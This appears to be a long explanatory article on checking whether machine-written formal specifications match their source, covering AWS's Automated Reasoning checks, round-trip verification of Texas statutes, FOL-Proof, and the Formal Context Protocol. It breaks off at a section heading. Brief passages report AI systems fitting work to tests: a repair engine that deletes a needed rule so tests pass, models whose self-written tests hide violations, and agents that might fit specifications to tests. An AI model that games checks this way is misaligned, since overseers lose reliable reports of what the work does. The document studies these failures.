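Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using one, cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and correct approvals from 317 to 169. Discarding approvals at random until 179 were left would have cut the wrong ones to about 14. Agreement seems to identify bad translations somewhat better than chance, but the difference is only four decisions. Since each case ran three times, those four could come from as few as two cases.

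Agreement among the language models' translations cannot reveal an error in the policy model, because the confidence formula does not include the rules M. The language models translate into the same variables using the same descriptions, and the solver then applies the same rules to whatever they agreed on.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* contains a small example of such an error. It describes a source document that requires "12+ months" of service for parental leave, but the rule it offers as the correction requires more than 12. For a similar case, it suggests a rule that full-time employees with 12 months or less are not eligible. Suppose a company's policy model contains both rules, and a chatbot tells a full-time employee with exactly 12 months of service that she is not eligible for leave. All three language models correctly translate this as full-time,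 12 months, not eligible. Confidence is 1.0, and the solver returns Valid along with the rule that proves it. She is entitled to leave under the source document, but adding more translators would not change the verdict because the error is in the policy model's rules.

Voting on the rules themselves would also be unsafe. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026), working at AWS, had a language model write several candidate formulas for each cloud-security requirement. They grouped equivalent candidates and took one from the largest group. The chosen formula was unsafe in 5 of 20 cases assessed by experts.

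Their alternative has a solver order the candidate formulas from strict to loose. The method starts from a strict formula that meets the requirement and moves toward looser ones. At each step, a language model checks whether everything the looser formula newly allows is still acceptable. If the model wrongly rejects a looser formula, the result is stricter than necessary, so only wrongly accepting one is dangerous. This method made a safe choice in all 20 cases. In a further 152, Acar and Goldweber found 3 unsafe choices, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

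### Vetting an airline's refund policy

People can find errors in the policy model that checking for agreement among translators can't reveal. In a case study, An and colleagues generated a policy model from the airline Ryanair's refund policy and compared it with a version that people had revised using the service's tools. They tested both versions on 62 items drawn from the policy's own sentences, a language model and three people.

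| | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Amazon's soundness (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8 | 25.0 |
| After vetting | 20 | 0 | 100 | 45.5 |

The revision took several person-hours and nearly doubled the number of correct approvals, which suggests that faults in the policy model had been blocking many good answers. The perfect score is weaker evidence, because the reviewers had held out only about a third of the tests and ran some of the others while revising. The set also contained only 18 answers that deserved refusal. A checker that wrongly approved 15 percent of such answers would still refuse all 18 about one time in twenty.

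One recurring fault involved exceptions. Ryanair's document begins with the broad statement that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they did not travel. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The service translated the two passages separately:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))

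(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

A human reader understands that the exception overrides the general rule, but in logic all rules apply at once. When a test described a passenger who was denied boarding and whose flight left without them, the general rule made the passenger ineligible and the exception made them eligible. No assignment of values satisfies both rules, so the service returned Impossible and displayed the two. Writing the exception into the general rule fixes this, because the rule then applies only to passengers who did not travel for a reason other than denied boarding.

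The contradiction arose because the service had translated the exception, though without connecting it to the general rule. If the service had missed the later section, the formal model would have contained the general rule without the exception, and a chatbot that told the stranded passenger "no refund" would have received a Valid verdict with no warning from the solver.

Vetting also raised questions that the document leaves open. It says passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is delayed by at least five hours, but someone at the airline has to decide whether this includes passengers who waited and then took the flight.

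### Reports and automatic repairs in 2026

AWS has since tried to make vetting easier. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links from rules and variables to the text they came from. The service also generates a fidelity report, which splits the document into numbered statements and shows which rules are based on each. According to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, the translation may have missed a statement that has no rules or variables attached, and the service may have inferred a rule that has no statement behind it. Such a report could have exposed an overlooked exception in the airline's policy, which the solver could not have detected on its own.

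The fidelity report also gives two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much of the document the policy model covers and one for how accurately the rules represent it. The accuracy score is an attempt to measure faithfulness. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains what the scores indicate but not how the service computes them. Each rule's score comes with a written justification, so a language model probably assigns it. If so, that model may also have misread the document, though a person can use the links to check the score.

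AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced that the service can also generate tests from the customer's document, in the form of sample questions and answers. This saves work, but the tests may repeat misreadings that are already in the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced two kinds of automatic repair. One changes the rules until the customer's tests pass, and the other rewrites variable descriptions so that the language models disagree less often. Fewer disagreements mean more definite verdicts, but if a new description resolves an ambiguity wrongly, the models will agree on the wrong reading and the customer will no longer be warned of the ambiguity. A person has to approve both kinds of change.

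AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* shows a repair engine correcting a policy model's rules. The model made anyone employed for at least 6 months eligible for parental leave, so the service approved an answer that promised leave to a part-time employee with 8 months, although the test's expected result was Invalid. The repair engine deleted the 6-month rule and added a rule that part-time employees are not eligible. All four tests then passed.

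Keeping the old rule and adding the new one would have produced a contradiction, as in the airline's policy, and the test would have failed with Impossible. A narrower repair would have limited the 6-month rule to employees who are not part-time. The engine deleted the rule instead, and may have removed the only basis for granting leave to anyone. Unless another rule grants leave, the answer "yes, you are eligible" to a full-time employee with ten years of service will now get Satisfiable instead of Valid. Failing to confirm a correct answer is safer than approving a wrong one, but the error shows that a policy model can pass every test after losing a rule it needed.

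AWS warns that refinement "optimizes to make tests pass" and can make a rule diverge from the source document. It advises customers to compare fidelity reports before and after a repair. But it also tells them to trust the test results over the list of changed rules, and in this example only the list showed what had been lost.

### "Up to 99% verification accuracy"

AWS advertises the service in stronger terms than its researchers use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) stated that such tools are "not guessing or predicting accuracy" and called the policies "expert-created", although a language model writes the first version and experts need not review it. *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) made its main claim in its title. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*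 (2025), published the same day, claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS was still using that phrase in February 2026.

In the test on ConditionalQA, ARc approved 14.9 percent of the correct responses. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent. The advertised figure is instead the rate of correct findings "given an unambiguous translation" into logic, according to a note at the end of AWS's article on refinement. The launch post does not describe the tests behind this figure. The condition excludes every answer on which the language models disagree, and a translation on which they all agree can still be wrong.

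AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (April 2026) promises "provably correct, auditable results". It argues against using one language model to judge another, on the grounds that one probabilistic system cannot provide a formal guarantee about another. The same objection applies to the language models that translate the document and the answers before the solver begins its proof.

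The technical documentation is more careful. It says that the translation "may contain errors" and that the result is correct if the translation is. It also promises answers "provably consistent with your policy". AWS uses "policy" to mean the set of formal rules and variables stored in the customer's account. A manager who takes the word to mean the company handbook will read this as a promise about the handbook, but the solver checks answers only against the formal rules.

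## Texas statutes translated into logic and back

An and colleagues could count Amazon's wrong approvals because people had labeled the answers in their test. Most laws have no agreed formal version, so researchers have nothing to compare a new translation with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes testing such a translation by a round trip. A language model turns the formula back into English and then turns that English into a second formula, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amazon's service instead compares several translations of the same original text.

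### One traffic rule

Take a simplified rule: a vehicle at a red light must stop, unless a police officer waves it through. The procedure could go like this:

1. The language model writes a formula for the rule:

```
(=> (and atRedLight (not wavedThrough))
    stops)
```

2. In a separate call, without the original rule, it translates the formula into English. Suppose it writes that a vehicle at a red light must stop if no officer waves it through, and that a vehicle must not stop if an officer does.
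3. In a third call, it formalizes this English without having the rule or the first formula:

```
(and (=> (and atRedLight (not wavedThrough))
         stops)
     (=> wavedThrough (not stops)))
```

4. The solver Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. It finds one: an officer waves a vehicle through, but the vehicle stops anyway. The first formula allows this and the second forbids it. If there were no such situation, the rule would pass.
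5. A language model receives all four texts and looks for the first step that changed the meaning. Here it should pick step 2, which turned permission to drive on into a duty.
6. The language model rewrites the English, using a description of the fault. The program then repeats step 3, because the second formula came from the faulty English, and tests for equivalence again. It allows up to three repairs per rule.

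The formulas draw on a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates, which every prompt includes. The researchers sketched this vocabulary by hand, had a language model extend it, and edited the result.

### How many rules passed

The experiment covered 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated both sets. The researchers compared their repair method with three alternatives: no repair, repairing a randomly chosen step, and starting over from the original rule.

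| Rules that passed | No repair | Random step | Starting over | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude (150 rules) | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
| Traffic, GPT (150) | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| Wildlife, Claude (77) | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Wildlife, GPT (76) | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |

Diagnosis helped Claude but not GPT, which identified the first step as faulty in 83 percent of its traffic diagnoses and 97 percent of its wildlife diagnoses. Most of this bias toward the first step came from the instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did everything else, 136 traffic rules and 72 wildlife rules passed, more than with any other method. Two reruns of the main experiment gave similar counts, except that diagnosis with Claude no longer did slightly better than starting over on the wildlife rules.

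No method repaired 26 of the rules. Some needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or a threshold that depended on another quantity. Exceptions also caused trouble because step 2 sometimes restated them in English as positive rules, which step 3 then formalized with the opposite meaning.

### Drift in meaning

Amrollahi and colleagues tested whether rules that pass are also more faithful by comparing each original rule with the English from step 2. They used BART-large, a small, older language model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. It compares the two texts in both directions, and thresholds sort each pair into one of six categories. They count a rule as drifting if its category is "contradiction" or "unrelated".

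| Rules that drifted, after diagnosed repair | Among rules that passed | Among rules that failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 12 of 128 (9.4%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 1.45 |
| Traffic, GPT | 17 of 124 (13.7%) | 9 of 26 (34.6%) | 2.52 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 1.88 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) | 1.88 |

Drift was thus 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed as among rules that passed. But most rules passed, so 57 of the 80 rules that drifted had passed.

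The drift measure itself uses a neural model, and Amrollahi and colleagues warn that such models rely too much on shared words. It also does not check the first formula, the one a user would keep. If step 2 garbles a correct formula, the rule may both drift and fail the equivalence test. Part of the link between drift and failure may therefore reflect bad back-translation rather than bad formalization.

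Repair raised the number of passes much more than it reduced drift. Across the four combinations of code and language model, passes rose from 258 to 378, while drifting rules fell only from 86 to 80. One reason is that repairing step 2 or 3 leaves the first formula unchanged. Claude attributed more than half of the faults it diagnosed to step 3.

In a small study, one of the researchers judged the faithfulness of 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. If the four faulty formulas had been spread at random, at least three would have been among those that failed about one time in five, so the difference could be due to chance. Equivalence isn't sufficient for faithfulness, as Amrollahi and colleagues note. They also call it necessary, but the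 8 faithful formulas that failed show that it isn't, which can happen because the later steps can introduce errors.

### An exception that never comes back

Suppose that in step 1 the language model overlooks the police officer and writes:

```
(=> atRedLight stops)
```

Step 2 correctly translates this as "A vehicle at a red light must stop." Step 3 turns that sentence back into the same formula, so the solver finds no difference and the rule passes on the first attempt. The diagnosis in step 5 would have compared the formula with the original rule, but it runs only when the two formulas differ. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect this kind of omission.

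The drift measure would not count this error even if its classifier worked perfectly. A duty to stop at every red light implies a duty to stop when no officer intervenes, but not the reverse. Pairs in which only one statement implies the other fall into a category that doesn't count as drift.

The test has this gap because the original rule plays no part in it. Write y for the first formula, B for translation into English and F for translation into logic. The rule passes if

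F(B(y)) ≡ y.

The statute influences y but does not appear in the condition. If B and F worked perfectly, every formula would pass, including one for an unrelated law. Better language models could therefore make the test less informative.

Clark and Katz (2026) demonstrated this effect in *FOL-Proof*. They took correct formulas from ProofWriter, a benchmark of simple English rules and facts, and made one change to each, such as removing a negation. They sent both the original and altered formulas on a round trip through a small language model. Ninety percent of the correct formulas came back equivalent, but so did 78 percent of the altered ones. On a second benchmark, the figures were 93 and 83 percent. On a third, with longer sentences, they were only 5 and 4 percent.

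These altered formulas were only slightly harder to translate than the originals. A language model's own mistakes differ because a rule that is hard to formalize may also be hard to put into English and back. A pass shows that the model can express the formula in English and recover it. This is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that errors in step 1 tend to occur with trouble in steps 2 and 3, and an exception cleanly dropped in step 1 causes no such trouble.

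### Bringing the original text back in

A back-translation is more useful if someone compares it with the original. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes a formal text in English without seeing the requirement it formalizes, and a second compares the description with that requirement. In the traffic example, the second model would compare a sentence that mentions a police officer with one that doesn't.

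They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts, scoring each method by averaging the share of faithful texts it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. Depending on the formal language, the method scored 88 to 93 percent, compared with 80 to 84 percent for a single language model that was given both texts. The method normally withholds the requirement from the first language model. When that model was given the requirement, the share of faulty texts caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because its descriptions then reflected the requirement as well as the formal text.

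The round trip's advantage may not last. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study, scored 91 to 95 percent in a single call, and adding a back-translation helped little. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the round trip did worse than direct judgment. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) caution that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct. A language model makes the final comparison because it is between two English texts, so the result is a judgment rather than a proof.

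### Readings derived from a grammar

FOL-Proof, from November 2026, uses no language model when it checks a formula. It analyzes the original sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, and lists the readings that the grammar allows. Fixed rules then turn each reading into a formula. "Every student saw a teacher" has two:

∀x (student(x) → ∃y (teacher(y) ∧ saw(x, y)))

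∃y (teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → saw(x, y)))

The students may have seen different teachers in the first reading, but they all saw the same one in the second. FOL-Proof certifies a language model's formula if Z3 proves it equivalent to either reading. It rejects the formula if it has searched all the readings it can handle and found no match. It abstains if it cannot finish the search, cannot interpret the sentence, or gets no answer from the solver.

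This check depends on the original sentence. If the sentence contains an exception that FOL-Proof can interpret, a formula that omits it should match none of the readings. On a benchmark of 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with an altered formula, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one. The best language-model judge accepted 99 percent of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the altered ones. That model was small and old, so a current one would probably do better.

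The perfect score also depended on separate conversion rules for the benchmarks, which differ in how they represent meaning. Clark and Katz wrote the rules with help from a language model and tested them partly on cases from the benchmarks. So a language model did contribute to FOL-Proof, but people can inspect the rules, which stay the same for every sentence.

A certificate depends on the assumption that every reading the grammar allows is legitimate. In 42 cases, FOL-Proof certified a wrong formula for a sentence of the form "As are not B". People use "Cats are not reptiles" to mean that no cat is a reptile. The grammar also allows the weaker reading "not all cats are reptiles", which would be true even if most of them were, and FOL-Proof certified formulas with that meaning.

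FOL-Proof covers only a limited part of English. Its default rules handle properties, relations, negation, "every" and "some", and certain conditionals. They exclude modal verbs such as "must" and "may", most expressions of time, quantifiers such as "most", unrestricted relative clauses, and pronouns that refer to earlier sentences. The target logic has no functions or equality, so it could not represent a vehicle's speed as a function that returns a number, as the Texas vocabulary does. FOL-Proof would therefore have to abstain on many traffic statutes.

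FOL-Proof abstained on 22 percent of the correct formulas even for ProofWriter's simple sentences. Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and all its premises. Every answer was right, but the program answered only 26 percent of the questions on ProofWriter, and 70 and 57 percent on two other benchmarks, because a single uncertified sentence blocked a question.

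### Flaws in reference translations

Even where reference translations exist, they can be wrong or arbitrary. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (*NEUROSTAR*, 2026) found this while preparing to test NeuroSTAR, their system for translating requirements into temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". They examined four published benchmarks and removed 154 of the 318 entries, or 48 percent.

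Almost half of these, 76 entries, were test examples that also appeared in the training data. Another 60 were ambiguous about timing, and the remaining 18 had formulas that were incorrect, trivially true or false, or incompatible with the version of temporal logic that NeuroSTAR uses. Only the last two groups, about a quarter of all entries, had references that were unsuitable as the single right answer. The researchers also reworded seven entries in which a word such as "there" could refer to two places.

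One ambiguous entry tells a robot to go first to one place, then go to a second and stay there. The reference formula allows the robot to visit the second place, then the first, and then return to the second. Saha and colleagues argue that the word "first" rules out that route. Both interpretations are defensible, but a translator that chooses the stricter one gets no credit.

Such entries can change which system scores higher. On one benchmark, an older system called AdaRule matched 78.9 percent of the references and NeuroSTAR matched 75.8 percent. After the researchers removed the entries with ambiguous timing, NeuroSTAR matched all the remaining references and AdaRule matched 81.6 percent. AdaRule originally led because it had learned from training examples the looser interpretation that the benchmark's creators preferred, which the English sentences did not indicate.

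NeuroSTAR itself works without references. Several language models translate the text into formulas, and a program finds sequences of events that some of the formulas allow and others forbid. Language models then judge which sequences fit the text, and the translators revise their formulas until they largely agree. If the translators all agree on a wrong formula, the system accepts it.

Saha and colleagues also applied NeuroSTAR to 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, for which no reference formulas existed. For each of the 106 usable formulas, human reviewers judged whether one short sequence of events that violated the formula also broke the law. A majority said it did for 89 formulas, or 84 percent. The researchers acknowledge that this test is weak, because one sequence reveals little about what else a formula allows or forbids. If a formula omitted the police officer from the red-light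 rule, the sequence might show only a vehicle running a red light, and reviewers could reasonably call that a violation.

The most common problem was that the vocabulary, a list of 352 basic propositions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, lacked propositions needed to express the law. For example, Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings, among other things. NeuroSTAR's formula requires only that the vehicle never drive aggressively, which a language model could easily translate into English and back.

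## Hardware and program code checked against machine-written requirements

A traffic law exists before anyone formalizes it. For a new program or chip, however, a language model may write the formal requirement itself, along with the design and the proof that the design meets the requirement. The verifier rejects a faulty proof but does not check the requirement itself.

### Loop invariants

Proofs about programs often need loop invariants, which are statements that are true before a loop starts and stay true after every pass through it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, had language models write invariants for C programs. In simplified form, one of their examples looks like this:

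```
a = 0
for j = 1 to m:
    either add 1 to a or subtract 1 from a
assert -m <= a <= m
```

Here m is positive, and each pass may go either way. One invariant that proves the assertion is

−(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1 and 1 ≤ j ≤ m + 1.

Frama-C, a verifier for C, checks three conditions:

1. The invariant holds at the start, where a = 0 and j = 1.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds afterwards. Each pass changes a by 1 and raises j by 1, so the permitted range for a widens fast enough.
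3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the assertion. The loop ends once j > m, and the invariant requires j ≤ m + 1. Therefore j = m + 1, and a lies between −m and m.

ChatGPT-4o's first attempt omitted the upper bound on j, so the third condition failed. The researchers' tool, LORIS, then prompted for a proof in ordinary words, used a language model to translate the steps into logic, and checked each one with an SMT solver. The solver showed that j > m does not imply j = m + 1, and the language model used this feedback to add the missing bound. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs.

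If LORIS mistranslates a step, the feedback may be misleading. Frama-C still checks the next invariant, so the error may waste a round but does not affect soundness. A false invariant fails one of the first two conditions, and one that is too weak fails the third. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason.

Nothing protects the assertion in the same way. Frama-C would also accept a program whose loop does nothing, because a would stay at 0, which lies between −m and m. If a was supposed to record the result of m votes for and against a motion, the assertion is far too weak, but all three conditions can still hold. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, points out that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches the user's intent.

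### A compressor that need not compress

Slides by Leo de Moura, who created Lean, describe a general-purpose AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, and the system proved this theorem about it, for all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The theorem rules out any loss of data, which is the worst thing a compressor could do. But two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, as would a compressor that doubles the size of every file, paired with a decompressor that undoes the doubling. Users know from the tests, not the theorem, that the converted library does more than this.

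Requiring every output to be shorter than its input would make the specification impossible to satisfy. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shortened them all would have to turn two different files into the same output. The specification has to state which files should shrink and by how much, or require something else, such as conformance to the zlib format. Conformance would exclude functions that return their input unchanged, though the format still permits uncompressed blocks.

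Small tests can expose such gaps. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) proposes sketching tests of a specification's precision before writing the proofs. For the compressor, a test could require that a thousand zeros shrink to fewer than 100 bytes. The round-trip theorem does not imply this, so trying to derive it from the theorem would fail and reveal the gap. The paper warns that such tests can miss gaps, that people still have to review them, and that AI agents might fit a specification to the tests.

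Errors are common even in specifications that researchers use as a standard. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents based on three language models to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified code in Lean, and found arguably erroneous reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER scores a generated specification by whether it is equivalent to the reference. They found that this method fails when the two express different but defensible readings of the task.

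### Where large projects get their requirements

One way to reduce the risk is to choose a requirement that hardly depends on the program's purpose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds arbitrary data to a library so that a testing tool can look for inputs that crash the library.

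*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) reports that an Anthropic project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The tests therefore determined what Claude had to prove. The article mentions no human review of the specifications.

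EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the program each test runs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. This requirement is almost the same for every library, which leaves less room for misunderstanding than a description of what each library should compute. It is also weak, because a library that ignored its input and returned at once would satisfy it. The proofs also do not cover functions that the tests never call.

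The proofs also depend on a formal model of RISC-V processors and Linux. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover risks from multithreading, dynamic linking or malfunctioning hardware. But the work was also useful beyond the certificates, because Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the libexpat library.

Other tests contain more specific requirements. *FVSpec*, from the software company Galois, uses language models to translate 11,039 tests from real Python projects into Lean specifications. Each test states a property that should hold for many inputs. The models have to infer that property from program code and describe Python's behavior in Lean, which brings back the translation errors that a uniform no-crash requirement largely avoids.

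When the formal model describes an existing program, researchers can test the model against that program. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They compared each translation with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. These tests can reveal translation errors, but not whether CPython does what its users want, because the translation should reproduce CPython's bugs too.

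Requirements for security protocols cannot be this simple. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties of the software behind the messaging service Signal. One is that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. An AI agent wrote the Lean specifications under human guidance, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs against the approved specifications. Nobody needs to read the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but they rest on 26,000 lines that readers have to trust. Those lines would fill 520 pages at 50 lines to a page, and they include the specifications and a description of how the processor works.

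Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, assumptions and modeling.

### Eight ways to certify a requirement falsely

The Formal Context Protocol is meant to find faults in machine-written requirements before anyone relies on a proof. Shashank (2026) tested it in *FCP* on circuit designs, a prompt, an AI agent and program code. Language models divide a request into separate requirements, each linked to an exact quotation, and flag ambiguous phrases. Two other language-model agents then formalize every requirement without seeing each other's work or the finished design. Shashank calls each formal version a reading.

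A verifier that checks a design M proves a statement of the form

M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ),

where A contains assumptions about the design's surroundings and φ is the requirement. The statement means that φ holds at every moment up to which A has held. Shashank lists eight situations in which the proof can be valid although the certificate is wrong. The examples below come from the study or illustrate its definitions.

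| Situation | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement never applies or excludes nothing | "If a request arrives, then true" | A proof that the condition never arises, or that every behavior satisfies the rule |
| The assumptions exclude something the design itself does | The proof assumes that a queue never signals that it is full, but it does so whenever it fills up | A state the design can reach in which the assumptions permit no further input |
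| The reading differs from what the author meant | A circuit should serve clients in turn, but the rule only shifts the priority by one position | A behavior that one reading accepts and another rejects |
| The requirements contradict each other | An email needs a greeting, three features and three benefits, a sentence for each, in fewer than seven sentences | An input for which no output meets every requirement |
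| The request leaves an output open | A price of 4.5 cents could round to 4 or 5 | Two permitted behaviors with the same history and different outputs |
| The requirements are too weak to notice a change | A compressor that copies its input still passes the round-trip proof | An altered design that still meets every requirement |
| A rule holds only as long as a black-box component behaves | A refund assistant waits for the customer's confirmation only if its language model chooses to | A violation when the component may output anything |
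| A verifier or a translation of the design is wrong | The compiler that turns rules into circuits has a bug | Two engines disagree, or a replay gives a different result |

Software can decide all of these except whether a reading matches the author's meaning. To check that, the protocol compares the two readings. If one accepts a behavior that the other rejects, at least one of them is wrong, and the author is asked whether that behavior should be allowed. The protocol ignores differences that arise only in behavior that other requirements already forbid.

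For program code, it certifies a requirement if the code satisfies both readings on a large set of test inputs, the readings are equivalent in the context of the other requirements, the requirement is not part of a contradiction, and its text has not been flagged as ambiguous. For some programs, solvers can extend the result to every input.

The refund assistant shows why black-box components need their own check. Shashank compared a version that passes on whatever the language model proposes with one that checks each proposal with ordinary code. The checked version enforced eight of nine rules for every possible output, and the ninth was part of a contradiction in the request. The unchecked version enforced none, and the solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund on the first turn. In 18 trial conversations, the language models never proposed anything the checks had to block, so testing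 alone could have made the checks look unnecessary.

### Free shipping from $50

One request in the study asks for a function that computes what a store's customer pays. Shipping costs $4.99 for orders under $50 and is free from $50. Another rule says that adding items to the cart must never lower the amount charged. Without discounts, the rules require

charge($49.99) = $49.99 + $4.99 = $54.98,

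charge($50.00) = $50.00, and

charge($50.00) ≥ charge($49.99).

No program can satisfy all three. Shashank gave the request to three Anthropic language models, which all noticed the conflict and resolved it differently:

- Claude Haiku 5.5 charged $4.98 for shipping on a $50.00 order. The total stayed at $54.98, but shipping wasn't free.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 made shipping free at $50.00, so the total dropped by $4.98.
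- Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the fee just below the threshold. An order of $49.98 paid 2 cents for shipping instead of $4.99.

The language models wrote between 134 and 745 tests for their own code, and the code passed them. Each model's tests reflected its own decision. Opus's code, for example, breaks the shipping rule as written but passed because its tests expect the reduced fee.

The protocol found the conflict in about a minute or less, before any code existed. It takes the numbers in the request, such as $50, and the values just above and below them, then uses a solver to check whether any outputs satisfy every rule for a pair of neighboring inputs. At $49.99 and $50.00, no outputs do. Whoever wrote the request must then decide which rule to relax at the threshold, whether the $50 refers to the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. If they let the total drop at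 the threshold, the protocol certifies Sonnet's code on all eight remaining requirements and reports that the other two programs break the shipping rule.

### Assertions for four hardware designs

Hardware engineers write assertions, formal statements about how a circuit must behave, and verifiers check the circuit against them. Shashank had two Claude Sonnet agents write assertions for each of four designs, including a queue and an arbiter, a circuit that controls which of several clients may use a shared resource. All 98 resulting formalizations were well formed, but only 44 were equivalent to the intended reading. The rest differed in timing, conditions or how they resolved contradictions.

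Versions of the designs with deliberate bugs violated a requirement in 244 cases. Verification that trusted the assertions certified 56 of these cases, or 23 percent. This is the share of violations that were missed, not the share of certificates that were wrong. It varied greatly among the eight sets of assertions. One set for the queue missed 30 of 53 violations, or 57 percent, while the other seven together missed 26 of 191, or 14 percent.

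One agent mistakenly treated the rule that a producer must not add data to a full queue as an assumption. The verifier therefore did not check what the queue does when a producer breaks the rule, and two of the agent's requirements became vacuous. Producers can always satisfy the assumption by waiting, so the protocol's check for impossible assumptions correctly did not flag it. The vacuity check and the comparison with the second reading both revealed the problem.

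Shashank also inserted 161 faults into correct readings, and the protocol flagged all of them. Seventy-one of the faults would have allowed a buggy design to pass. Of those 71, 68 were of three kinds that disable a requirement: replacing its conclusion with "true", making it apply at the wrong time relative to a reset, and assuming that its condition never occurs. These three kinds made up only 104 of the 161 faults. Like missing preconditions in planning, they make acceptance easier.

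The protocol certified none of the 244 violations, but it also approved far fewer requirements on the correct designs.

| Condition for accepting a requirement | Accepted on correct designs (of 104) | Violations accepted on buggy designs (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's reading passes | 92 | 56 |
| Both agents' readings pass | 77 | 10 |
| Both pass and are equivalent, given as few other requirements as possible | 64 | 5 |
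| Both pass and are equivalent, given all the other requirements | 31 | 0 |
| Both pass and are equivalent on their own | 7 | 0 |

Requiring both readings to pass removed most of the false certificates and lost only 15 acceptances. Removing the last 10 false certificates lost another 46 acceptances. The result of zero false certificates is less reassuring than it would be if the 244 cases were unrelated, because they come from four designs with 28 inserted bugs.

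### Contradictory requests and the tests that passed

Shashank planted a contradiction in each of ten coding tasks, including the checkout function. In another task, a program must hide most of a card number but keep the last four digits visible, and never show more than a quarter of the digits. These rules conflict for a 12-digit number, because a quarter of it is three digits. All three language models chose to show three. They resolved the contradiction the same way in all nine tasks other than the checkout function, and in eight of those nine their programs gave the same answers on every test input.

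All 30 programs violated the request even though they passed their authors' tests, which ranged from 18 to 745 per program. Trusting the tests would have certified all 33 violations in the study, while the protocol certified 3.

The figure of 33 out of 33 does not indicate how often tests miss errors in ordinary programming. The request was contradictory, so every program had to violate at least one rule, and a capable language model will usually write tests that match its own solution. The models' summaries mentioned the contradiction for 25 of the 30 programs, so a customer who read them would usually have learned of it, but software that approves code whenever its tests pass would have missed it.

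### When both readings make the same choice

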